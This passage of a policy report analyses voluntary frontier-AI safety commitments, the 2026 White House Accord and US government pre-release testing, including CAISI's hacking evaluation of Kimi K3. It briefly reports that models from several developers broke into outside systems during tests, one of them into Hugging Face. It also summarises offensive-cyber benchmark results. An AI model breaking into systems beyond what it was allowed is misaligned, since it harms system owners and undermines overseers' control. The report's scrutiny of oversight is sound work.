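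In the most demanding of the Seoul commitments, companies promised not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they could not contain. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped their own pledges to pause, in some cases by making them depend on what competitors do. The Seoul text makes no exception for competition, but it lets signatories change their approach if they explain the change publicly, as Anthropic has done at length. Read strictly, Anthropic's policy now falls short of its Seoul promise, although a more generous reading is that the clause on changes allows it. The generous reading is too broad, because it would let a company escape any of the commitments by publishing its reasons.

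### Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

The best-known accusation of a broken promise concerns Google. On 25 March 2025 the company released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its strongest model, without a safety report. Google called the release experimental and said it would publish a report when the model became generally available. In mid-April it published a model card, a short summary of the model's abilities and tests. Critics said the card contained too little information about dangerous capabilities.

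In August, TIME reported that 60 British parliamentarians had signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to frontier development, organised the letter. The signatories wanted Google to treat a model as deployed once the public can use it, publish safety reports on a fixed timetable, and disclose which government bodies and outside testers had examined each model, and when. Google replied that it was honouring its public commitments, including those made in Seoul, and that Gemini 2.5 had gone through rigorous checks, some of them by the UK AI Security Institute.

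The wording helps Google in several places. The Seoul companies promised to assess risks before deployment but set no deadline for publishing the results. They said they should consider outside evaluations "as appropriate", which is hard to breach. They also offered to share more detailed information with trusted parties such as their home governments, meaning the governments of the countries where they are headquartered. Google DeepMind is in London, but Google's home government is that of the United States, so the British parliamentarians had a weaker claim to that information than they may have expected.

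They were still right about the main point, because the Seoul signatories also reaffirmed the practice of publicly reporting what their models can do and where they fall short, and a report that appears weeks after launch doesn't help people who have already started using the model. If an "experimental" label is enough to postpone the report, a company can decide for itself when the promise begins to apply. Likewise, a government tester who finishes after the release may still find something useful, but can't affect the decision to release.

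Four developers agreed at the Bletchley summit in Britain in November 2023 to open their models to testing before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* cites a Politico report from April 2024 that three of the four had not yet done so.

### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against large-scale risks from technology, publishes its index twice a year. For the July 2026 edition, its staff collected evidence on 37 indicators in six areas, including testing and whistleblowing, and sent the companies a survey. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the areas they knew. They could weigh the indicators as they liked, and the institute averaged their grades.

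Anthropic received the highest grade, a C-plus. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C, Meta a D-plus, and Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D-minus. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

All three leaders received a C-plus for risk assessment, the area closest to capability monitoring. The reviewers found that no company had run a human uplift trial on the flagship model under review. These trials compare how well people perform a dangerous task with and without the model's help, and give much more direct evidence of risk than a model's score on written questions. Almost no company had its evaluations independently reviewed. Only OpenAI disclosed how its outside testing related to internal use, and it acknowledged that the testing finished after the model was already in broad use inside the company.

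Mistral objected to the index, telling Axios that the method penalises open models like its own (*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, 2026). Mistral publishes its weights, so businesses that use a model can add whatever safeguards they need. The company also warned against letting a handful of companies decide in private what is safe for everyone else. Its complaint about the method is reasonable for some of the safeguard indicators, but it doesn't explain why Mistral has not published the framework it promised in 2024. Testing before release is arguably more important for an open model, because the developer can't take the weights back.

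There are other reasons to be cautious about the grades. Axios pointed out that the institute has long pressed for aggressive action on catastrophic risk, and that several reviewers share its concerns. The indicators also include whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence and whether it answered the institute's survey, neither of which is evidence of good testing. But these are two of ten indicators in one of six areas, so with equal weights they would account for only about 3 percent of the overall grade.

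A bigger weakness is that the institute has to assume the companies' official reports are true. Only five of the nine companies answered the survey, and xAI failed to answer for the first time since the first edition. The index also draws on indicators and evidence from SaferAI, where Stelling and colleagues work, so when the index and their study both find the frameworks weak, the two findings are not fully independent.

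### Could a broken promise count as deception?

Rost finds that voluntary commitments meet none of the three conditions for accountability (information, debate and judgment) and rates them as "failing", the lowest of four grades. All of Rost's ratings are conceptual judgements by one analyst, who also devised the framework behind them and offers the wider patterns as hypotheses for others to test. This rating is a little harsh on information, since Wang and colleagues found public evidence for about half of what the companies had promised, and Google did reply to the parliamentarians' letter. Rost's case is much stronger on consequences, because Google could have ignored the letter without legal penalty.

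Companies that break their voluntary commitments might face consequences under American consumer law. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans deceptive business practices, and the ban can cover promises a company had no duty to make. Under the commission's 1983 policy statement, a claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect their choices.

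The commission has used this power against broken promises about privacy. Facebook settled one such case by accepting an order that required regular outside assessments, and in 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion for violating that order. Regulators have also acted against companies over their claims about AI. In 2024 the commission acted against DoNotPay, which had advertised a "robot lawyer" without testing whether it performed as well as a human lawyer. That year, Pieces Technologies, a healthcare AI company, settled with the attorney general of Texas over the error rates it had advertised, but denied any wrongdoing.

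These cases involved fairly specific claims about a product. No regulator is known to have brought a deception case over a developer's promise to test a frontier model for dangerous capabilities, and such a case would be harder to win. A promise to test "as appropriate", under an approach that may change, is difficult to prove false. A statement in a system card that the company completed a particular test before release would be much easier to challenge. A regulator would also have to show that the promise mattered to customers, which is plausible for a bank or a hospital choosing a supplier but less so for someone who wants help with an essay.

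The people most at risk may not be customers. The hospital that criminals attacked with Larkfield's model may not have bought anything from Larkfield or read its promises. A deception case could still protect such people indirectly by making the company more careful about what it claims. Even a modest order could help if it required the company to report regularly to a regulator and submit to outside assessments, as Facebook's did. A first violation often leads to this kind of order rather than a large fine.

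Enforcement of this kind would also give companies a reason to promise less. Anthropic would be the most exposed to it because it has published the most detailed framework, while DeepSeek would face little risk because it never signed the Seoul commitments and has no framework to violate.

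## What did six companies promise the White House in 2026?

On 29 September 2026, six companies and the President signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the most recent set of voluntary promises. The companies agreed to monitor their frontier models, to have both their own staff and an outsider check the controls, and to have a board committee oversee this work. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, pointed out that the companies were already doing some of these things or had promised them before. The Accord is new mainly in how it connects these measures inside each company, and it does much less to make the companies answer to anyone outside.

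### Who signed, and what they mean by "super intelligence"

The text fills one page and the signatures fill a second. The four measures in the text make up a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", and some commentators use that name for the whole document.

Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Jensen Huang for Nvidia and Elon Musk for xAI. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed in place of its chief executive, Sam Altman. Some reports list SpaceX instead of xAI, because xAI is now part of SpaceX. Nvidia is best known for the chips that other companies use to train their models, but it develops models too.

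Four of the seven companies that made the first White House commitments in July 2023 also signed the Accord, but Amazon, Microsoft and Inflection did not. Every signatory is American, so the Accord doesn't cover Mistral or any Chinese developer.

In this document, "superintelligence" just means AI, although the word usually means AI that far surpasses human beings. The promises therefore apply to the models that companies are training and selling now. On the day of the signing, Trump also ordered the government to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). In *AISN #83*, the newsletter of the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) also warn readers about this usage and describe the document as a set of voluntary commitments to safety practices.

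### The four layers

The Accord divides the work into four layers. The table follows Mascellino's account of them, and its last column lists the main questions the companies can still decide for themselves.

| Layer | Who acts | Who checks | Still open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Staff who monitor each model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developer intends) | An internal checking team | Which tests to run, and which results should stop a release |
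| Internal checks | A team that confirms the controls work and that colleagues fix any problems | The outside auditor and the board committee | How independent the team is, and how fast the fixes must come |
| Outside audit | An independent auditor or evaluator | The board committee | Who qualifies, who sets the scope, and what the auditor may see |
| Board oversight | An independent committee of directors | Nobody | What counts as independent, and whether the committee must approve a release |

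The internal controls must cover hacking and biological and chemical threats. Companies must also ensure that their models do not break into outside systems in unintended ways, as models from three of the signatories had already done during tests. Mascellino gives only examples of the risks covered, and they do not include automated AI research, for which Anthropic has a separate threshold.

The controls apply during training as well as deployment. This largely closes the gap the 2023 commitments left for internal use, if the companies count use by their own staff as deployment.

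The Accord would also have helped at Larkfield, where nobody had to confirm that the hacking filter worked. An internal team would have had that job, an outsider would have checked the team's work, and both would have reported to a board committee, so people would have known whom to ask if the filter still failed.

The decision to release the model might have been the same. The four layers include no capability threshold and no point at which a company has to delay a launch. The audit is also narrower than many people will assume, because the auditor assesses only whether the company's controls are working. If Larkfield's filter is designed to block nine out of ten hacking requests and does so, the auditor can truthfully report that it works, even if the tenth request is enough to shut down a hospital. Someone still has to judge whether the control is strong enough, and the Accord lets the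 company set its own standard for that.

The board committee may be the biggest change for some signatories. Google's internal councils now decide how to respond to a dangerous result, but independent directors will have to receive the reports. OpenAI has less to change because it had already given a board committee authority to delay launches.

### Who has to answer to whom?

Inside each company, the arrangement comes close to Bovens's definition of accountability. The managers who run the controls must report to the board committee, which can question them, and the board can dismiss the chief executive. The committee also hears separately from the internal checkers and the outside auditor, which makes a failure harder to hide. This assumes that the directors are free to act. At Meta, Zuckerberg controls a majority of the votes, so he can replace the members of the committee that would oversee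 him.

Most of the definition is missing from the relationship between the companies and everyone else. The Accord provides for no public authority to receive reports or impose sanctions, an objection Görgen (2026) raised in *The AI "owners" are in and out of control*. Duball noted in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody had announced a way to enforce it. The text also had no deadline.

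None of the four layers involves publishing anything. The Accord is weaker in this respect than the 2023 commitments, which included public reports. Nobody can score the Accord the way Wang and colleagues scored those commitments unless the companies volunteer the evidence.

Trump called the Accord "morally binding" and, as quoted in CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls*, "almost like a constitution". The first description has some merit, since Bovens allows for moral duties, and executives who make a promise beside a president have some reason to fear embarrassment if they break it. But they will be embarrassed only if somebody finds out. The comparison with a constitution is weaker, because courts usually enforce constitutions.

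When asked about AI that isn't used for good, Trump said the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA would deal with it. Duball noted that he left out the Federal Trade Commission. The three agencies he named can pursue a criminal who misuses a model, but a deception case against a developer would fall mainly to the commission. The Accord might make such a case a little easier, because whether a company has hired an independent auditor is a clear question of fact.

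### The Super Intelligence Force

At the signing, Trump spoke of a committee of about ten people who would "watch over the whole enterprise", and said that he would choose someone to oversee the agreement after consulting the industry. Within a week he announced what appears to be that committee, the Super Intelligence Force. Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, reported that Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, would lead it and that its members would include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent.

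Clayton's time as chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission, from 2017 to 2020, may matter more here than the intelligence post. The commission regulates American financial markets and supervises the bodies through which stockbrokers regulate themselves. A former chair will know what an auditor can and cannot establish, and how companies behave when they choose and pay their own auditors.

The Force could become the outside forum that the Accord lacks. Its members are senior enough to get an answer from any of the six chief executives. But they have large departments to run, and supervising six developers takes staff who can read an audit report and recognise a weak test. CAISI (now CAISSI), the Commerce Department's testing centre, is the obvious place to find such staff. In November the Associated Press reported that the administration had not said how it would monitor the companies.

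A forum must also be willing to impose consequences, and the administration has made that harder for itself. Hours before the signing, Trump promised not to limit AI development or support calls for "guardrails", and said "I will never stifle the growth" of the technology. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports that Vance said that day that the administration preferred working with AI companies to regulating them. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

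The government can apply pressure informally, because it buys AI systems and every signatory wants its goodwill. But companies can't easily predict this pressure, and officials could apply it for reasons unrelated to safety. A published rule with a modest penalty would probably do more to change how a company tests its models.

### Auditors by the end of December

The first deadlines emerged more than two months after the signing. On 6 December, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reported that the six companies will hire outside auditors by 31 December and have set dates in January for control standards and board reviews. This is an improvement because outsiders can now check whether the companies are on time, as they could with the Seoul promise to publish a framework.

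The companies are due to hire their auditors before they finish the control standards, although an auditor normally compares what a company does with an existing standard. This order could help if the auditors help to write the standards, since they will know which claims they can't verify. But if each company first negotiates its auditor's scope and access in private, the standards may end up describing whatever those contracts already allow.

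It is not yet clear who the auditors will be. The Accord allows an "auditor or evaluator", so either an accounting firm or a nonprofit that tests models could qualify. Anthropic might meet the deadline by extending its existing arrangements with outside evaluators. xAI probably has more work to do, judging by its failing grade in the July edition of the AI Safety Index.

Even if a company hires an auditor on time, results are very unlikely to appear before 2027, and the company could still decline to disclose who the auditor is, which models and controls the auditor will examine, or whether the auditor may publish a conclusion. Those details matter more than the hiring date. An auditor who sees only the written procedures, or tests only the consumer version of a product, will miss a filter that engineers never switched on.

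### Could the six companies regulate themselves?

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. These meetings could remain discussions, or they could lead to a self-regulatory organisation, an industry body that writes and enforces rules for its own members, often under a government agency. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londoño (2026) of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, sees the Accord as a path towards a standard for self-regulation. Londoño considers the framework "in many ways a positive step" but says it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

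The January standards might serve as a first rulebook, but the companies would also need to give the new body inspectors, a way to settle disputes and the power to penalise members. Above all, members would need a reason to stay when the body rules against them. An AI developer that left the Accord now would lose only some goodwill, whereas an American stockbroking firm generally can't do business with the public unless it belongs to the industry's regulatory body.

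A body of this kind could solve one problem the Accord creates. If each company chooses and pays its own auditor, a strict auditor may lose the contract to a more lenient one. The body could collect fees from all its members and assign the auditors itself, so that no company could drop an auditor for finding too much. But six large companies would have considerable influence over rules that smaller competitors might also have to follow, and they might prefer rules that only a large company can afford. A government agency with the power to reject those rules would reduce that danger, but the Accord does not involve one.

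### The case for self-policing, and against it

Trump's own argument for self-policing was about expertise. He said, "It's very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models." He is partly right, because a developer's staff know their model better than any visitor, and outsiders depend on them for access and explanations. But government testers in the United States and Britain already examine frontier models, so the difficulty doesn't justify doing without them and is a better argument for giving them more time and access.

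A stronger defence is that the technology changes too fast for fixed rules. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, told Rugaber and colleagues that the Accord balances regulation with the freedom needed for innovation, including work on making models safer. Anthropic found that it could not keep specifying even its own tests in advance, and legislators would probably do worse. However, a law could require each developer to have an independent audit without listing the tests, and leave the auditor and the developer to keep the methods up to date.

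The Accord may also ease competitive pressure. Some developers' safety policies depend on what their rivals do, and a joint promise gives these developers less excuse to wait for one another. Huang said at the White House that the developers were "moving together as one". The promise would have more effect if each company could see whether the others were keeping it, which is another reason for them to publish something.

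Wheeler (2026), a former chair of the Federal Communications Commission who now writes for the Brookings Institution, objects in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* that the companies remain free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. This is the Accord's most serious weakness. A company can keep every promise with a short list of controls, a small checking team and an auditor whose contract covers little, and outsiders may be unable to distinguish it from a company that does much more. The January standards could answer much of this objection if they set a minimum scope for every signatory.

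The internal layers also depend on managers listening to bad news. On the day of the signing, according to Duball, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about security months before one of its models broke into Hugging Face. Company emails reportedly showed executives calling for faster testing, which then went ahead without adequate security checks. The Accord deserves credit for including a direct line from the checking team to independent directors. Such a line might have helped at OpenAI, but only if someone had used it and the directors had been willing to overrule executives who were in a hurry.

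Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, doubted that anyone should put "so much faith in self-policing" when the consequences of such incidents will grow as models improve. Alex Pascal, who heads the Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, argued that the only way to reduce the harm is through legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers. That goes too far, since OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns the day before the signing, apparently without any law forcing it to. But Pascal is right that much of the harm from unsafe decisions falls on the public, and a company that weighs only its own losses will tend to spend too little on preventing other people's.

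Euronews' *Unlike the EU, Trump's new AI pact lets tech companies police themselves* (2026) draws the contrast with Europe in its headline. The signatories did not present the Accord as a permanent substitute for law. Its text allows that "it may make sense to codify these steps" over time. Zuckerberg called the Accord "a start", and Amodei said on the day of signing that the mechanism for addressing the risks was "still under discussion".

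Congress is unlikely to settle that discussion soon. Trump still opposes federal legislation, and House Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters that technological change had "rendered obsolete" the ideas in an earlier House report on AI and that consensus was "elusive". The companies can revise a voluntary agreement much faster than Congress can pass a law, and they can do so without consulting the people who would be harmed if the agreement failed.

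## What does the US government test before a release?

The Accord doesn't assign any public body to check the companies' work. Government staff test some frontier models before release under two other voluntary arrangements. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, has agreements with individual developers. Executive Order 14409 created a separate review for models with advanced hacking ability. The most important decision in that review is made by the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and helps protect the government's own. Neither arrangement lets the testers stop a launch.

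### CAISI's agreements with developers

OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first testing agreements in August 2024. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI joined them on 5 May 2026, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. By then CAISI had renegotiated the older agreements to fit the Commerce Secretary's instructions and the administration's AI Action Plan. Axios's *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* reports that a spokesperson confirmed the partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic were continuing on updated terms. Meta and Nvidia, which later signed the Accord, were not among these five.

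CAISI can examine a model before and after its release. Testing after release is useful because developers keep improving the software around the model. Developers often give CAISI a version with reduced safeguards. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings, where evaluators can, for example, compare a model's answers with secret information about weapons. Experts from other agencies can take part, and they give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, which CAISI runs.

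By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, or about two a month since the first agreements. Some were of advanced models that had not yet been released.

If CAISI finds something dangerous, it can tell the developer and other agencies, but it can't delay the release or order a fix. NIST lists only "voluntary product improvements" among the benefits for safety. A month after the first agreements were signed, *The US Government's AI Safety Gambit* (Haven, 2024) pointed out that their full text was not public and that the announcement did not define which findings would call for action or set any consequence for ignoring them. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) adds that those agreements did not provide for telling the public about the tests.

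A developer has reason to listen to CAISI because it wants the government's goodwill and because it would look reckless if criminals exploited a weakness CAISI had already pointed out. The second reason applies only if the warning becomes public.

### How CAISI tested Kimi K3

CAISI has published some of its work, including a hacking test of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Moonshot released the model on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute tested it together and published their first results on 23 July, when people could use the model but not yet download it.

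*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) relies on two tests. The first, ExploitBench, uses 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The testers show the model a flaw, and the model has to turn it into a working attack. It earns credit for each stage, from crashing the program up to running any code on the target. Kimi K3 scored 32 percent, while GLM-5.2, previously the strongest open model at hacking, scored 24 percent. However, Kimi K3 never reached the last stage, which the best models reached for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

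The second test is a simulated company network called The Last Ones, with about 20 machines and a 32-step attack path. A human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete the attack. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the most capable American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 finished the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. In earlier tests, the two best models finished it in six and seven of ten attempts.

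With only ten attempts, the 95 percent confidence interval for the success rate is about 2 to 40 percent for one success and about 40 to 89 percent for seven. Kimi K3 is therefore very probably weaker than the best model at this task, but the test is too small to measure how much weaker.

The testers also rate models on a common scale, which combines many tasks and works much like a chess rating. A gain of 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. If a model solves one in eleven tasks (odds of 1 to 10), a model rated 400 points higher solves about half of them, and one rated 800 points higher solves about 91 percent. Kimi K3's rating is based only on ExploitBench, so its margin of error is wider than for the other models.

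For the American models, the testers switched off the product's external safeguards. This was unnecessary for Kimi K3, because its own safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. The testers concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own if somebody told it to and gave it a way in. They noted that the practice network was easier to attack than a real one because nobody was defending it, setting off alarms carried no penalty, and its designers had made sure that an attack route existed.

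CAISI's other published work is similarly careful. NIST explains that the centre fixed its list of benchmarks before testing DeepSeek V4, another Chinese model, so that the results could not influence the choice. In DeepSeek's own report, the model had looked competitive with frontier American models. On benchmarks missing from that report, including one that CAISI had kept private, it did worse on some tests of reasoning and multi-step work. This is a good argument for outside testing, since developers naturally report the tests that their models do well on.

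All of these reports are about Chinese models, and the administration has an interest in showing that they trail American ones. The scores may be accurate, but officials choose which evaluations to publish.

### Executive Order 14409, step by step

Section 3 of the order, as printed in the Federal Register, gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days from 2 June 2026 to set up a review of new models. They had to consult the Commerce Department through the director of NIST.

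Their first task was to create a classified benchmark, a set of tests of how well a model can hack, and to set a threshold on it. A model that passes the threshold is a "covered frontier model". The benchmark measures only hacking, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking would not be covered.

The NSA director decides whether a model qualifies. The director has to consult other officials, including the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA. NIST is not on that list, so CAISI has no assigned part in the decision, although it has years of experience with such tests. The law firm Ropes & Gray called it a significant choice to have an intelligence agency lead the evaluation of commercial products. It also warned that developers may not know beforehand whether a model will qualify. Larkfield, for instance,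 would know its model's score on its own hacking test, but not how the model would do on a test Larkfield had never seen.

Officials also had to design a voluntary framework for developers. Under it, a developer can ask the government whether a model still in development is covered, and can let the government use a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". The developer can also help the government choose those partners, who get early access so they can strengthen important systems such as power grids and hospitals.

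The 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, so the public may have to wait longer. Suppose Larkfield hands over its model on 1 June and gives the government all 30 days. A trusted partner, such as a company that protects hospital networks, could start using the model on 1 July. If Larkfield gives that company two weeks to find and repair flaws, the public gets the model on 15 July.

An earlier draft reportedly allowed 90 days (Gizmodo, *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*). Thirty days is enough for the kind of hacking test CAISI publishes. The first Kimi K3 results took a week, and CAISI (2026) finished its assessment of GLM-5.2 22 days after the model's release. But 90 days would have given developers more time to fix problems and testers more time to check the fixes. Thirty days is also a maximum, so a developer in a hurry could offer only ten.

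Section 3 ends with a provision that it must not be read as authorising a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for new models. This gives developers limited protection, because it only restricts what officials can do under that section. The order also leaves agencies' existing legal powers intact and gives nobody a right to enforce it in court.

Ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department used one of those other powers. Its Bureau of Industry and Security, which controls exports, sent Anthropic a directive on 12 June. Protect Democracy's *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026), filed in a lawsuit over government records, alleges that Anthropic had ninety minutes to comply and that the directive led to a worldwide suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to the complaint, the government had never before used this authority to control access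 to an AI model. The bureau first restored Mythos 5 for a limited group of trusted partners, then lifted all the controls on 30 June.

The government can therefore make a model unavailable, at least sometimes, without any published rule about when it will do so. Ropes & Gray had already predicted that companies might come to feel they must accept the voluntary review, and developers that saw a competitor lose two products in ninety minutes are unlikely to refuse a review when the government asks for one.

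| | CAISI's agreements | Executive Order 14409 |
|---|---|---|
| Abilities tested | Those related to national security | Hacking |
| Who judges the result | CAISI, with help from other agencies | The NSA director |
| Access before release | Yes, but the terms are not public | Up to 30 days before trusted partners get the model |
| If the model is dangerous | The developer may choose to improve it | The developer and the government can choose who gets it first |
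| Published so far | Announcements and some evaluations | The order, but not the benchmark, threshold or framework |

### The framework that nobody outside may read

On 3 August 2026 a White House official said that the framework was complete but did not say what it contained or when companies would start using it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The order classifies the benchmark and the threshold but not the framework, so many people had expected to see the framework. The official said that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

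Officials went through the document with company staff the next day. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would get the details, and that it was unclear who the trusted partners would be or whether they could include foreign governments. Five weeks later, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the White House had still not released the document.

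Most of what the public knows comes from people who attended the briefing or heard about it. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the framework applies to closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose a national security risk. A person familiar with the briefing told Nolan that officials had not clearly defined "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk". Companies should submit a model when it is nearly ready for launch, and officials from several agencies will review it. The officials will keep the model in a high-security environment, log access in detail and limit which employees can use it. Nolan understands this limit to cover the developer's own staff as well.

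Testing a nearly finished model lets testers see roughly what customers will get, including the final safeguards. But the test comes after most internal use. If Nolan is right about staff access, the rule would restrict internal use for the first time, but only for 30 days near the end of development.

Open models appear to be outside the framework, which is hard to justify on safety grounds because their weights can't be recalled once released. CAISI judged GLM-5.2, an open Chinese model released in June, to be about as good at hacking as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February. On that evidence, a dangerous ability may reach an open model about four months after it appears in a closed one. The review can still help, because trusted partners can use the time to repair their systems, but it can't keep the ability from criminals for long. The US government has no practical way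 to make a Chinese company submit a model for review, but it could invite American developers of open models to do so.

Smaller companies and those that publish their models' weights have complained to Nolan that the framework could favour the largest developers. Some don't know whether they may submit a model or what would happen if they did. They worry that customers will prefer closed models that seem to have government approval. Others said that being left out could also help smaller companies, since they would face fewer hurdles. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that a coalition from the left and the right wants the framework published, and that officials largely left developers of open models out of the preview.

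These companies have a commercial interest, but they are right about the information. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google could begin preparing when they saw the draft. A smaller company that expects to build a covered model next year can't prepare or tell how close it is to the threshold.

Other critics disagree about how strict the rules should be but also object to the secrecy. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that wants enforceable federal rules, said in a public post that a rulebook known only to technology companies "doesn't work". Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, called the arrangement a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". The AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, objects that the leaked details leave out many of the main concerns about AI safety. The order's focus on hacking supports that complaint,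 although CAISI's agreements are broader.

### Who checks the testers?

CAISI receives $10 million a year. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), an Associated Press story from 8 November, puts this at about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Haven noted in 2024 that leading AI researchers could earn nearly $1 million a year in the private sector. At that salary, CAISI's whole budget would pay for about ten of them.

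The centre has also had trouble keeping a director. Collin Burns, formerly of Anthropic, reportedly lost the job after four days in April 2026. His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). Arvind Raman, the head of NIST, became acting director and still held both jobs in November.

According to Gizmodo's summary of a June *Wall Street Journal* story, administration officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to pause its public reports while they put the executive order into effect. The pause can't have been complete at first, because the Kimi K3 results came out about six weeks later. But in August members of Congress began asking why the reports on AI systems had stopped, and by November the centre had stopped publishing its research, according to the Associated Press.

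Meanwhile, control over the centre has been moving towards the White House. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays a report that three senior CAISI officials would move there and answer to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. Six months earlier, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had reportedly invited the two men to help manage CAISI. In November, two former government officials, who asked for anonymity to protect current staff, told the Associated Press that the White House arrangement was informal.

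Some people see advantages in this. Officials who work close to the president could give the centre more prominence and perhaps more money, which it clearly needs. A developer's chief executive is also more likely to respond to the White House than to an office inside NIST. OpenAI, one of the companies CAISI tests, has asked policymakers to give the centre more funding and support.

Critics fear that officials will soften or bury findings to please the technology industry. This fear is harder to dismiss because CAISI no longer publishes its results, so outsiders can't compare them with what the companies report. Cairncross, who reportedly helped stop the publications, would also supervise some of the staff who write them. Money and prominence are real benefits, but Congress could provide the money without changing who supervises the tests.

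An informal reporting line also recreates the problem of many hands, this time among the people who are supposed to check the companies. Congress can question the Commerce Secretary about CAISI because it is part of the Commerce Department. But if CAISI's staff take instructions informally from somebody else, the secretary may not know what they were told, and Congress may have no written order to request.

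On 7 August the nonprofit Protect Democracy asked four government bodies, under the Freedom of Information Act, for the text of the framework, the terms for joining, the names of the participants and the criteria for choosing trusted partners. It did not ask for the classified benchmark or threshold. On 1 September it sued the four bodies.

The government handed over 132 pages within two weeks, but Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found that officials had blacked out nearly everything of interest. The two sides reached an agreement in September, but in November Cairncross's office declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Because of the lawsuit, officials have replied to questions, as accountability requires, but they have explained little so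 far.

### Would research centres make better judges?

In October, the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) pointed out a flaw in the design of the NSA's role. The NSA director helps set the standard for a covered frontier model and then decides which models meet it. If the benchmark misses an important kind of attack, the same agency will apply that benchmark to every model, and nobody with the right expertise will be in a position to notice.

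The federation wants the Defense Department to appoint federally funded research centres as assessors. These centres do long-term technical work for the government under contract. Its examples include Lincoln Laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, and centres run by MITRE and the Institute for Defense Analyses. An assessor would examine the evidence on a model, and officials with security clearance would still make the final decision. The government already does something similar under its FedRAMP programme when it buys cloud computing.

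The centres have secure buildings, technical staff and past projects in AI and cybersecurity. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on AI developers for money. They would therefore be more financially independent than an auditor whom a developer chooses and pays, as the Accord allows. They plausibly have the expertise too, since researchers at Carnegie Mellon developed ExploitBench, the test that CAISI used on Kimi K3.

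The assessors' independence from the government is more doubtful. The Defense Department, which includes the NSA, would appoint them, and the federation mentions their existing relationships with the agencies that run the benchmark. A centre that hopes to renew a defence contract may hesitate to tell the NSA that its test is poor. The proposal would work better if the assessors also sent their findings to Congress, so that lawmakers could see any disagreement with the NSA. The assessors would also need part of the 30 days, or access to the model at the same time as the government's testers.

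The federation's other recommendation, which would take fewer resources, is that NIST consult the NSA and CISA and then publish criteria for trusted partners based on what an organisation does. A regional hospital group or a volunteer project that maintains widely used software could then see whether it qualified. At present, an applicant that is refused cannot tell whether the reason was a sensible judgement about security or a preference for a political ally.

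### How much has to be secret?

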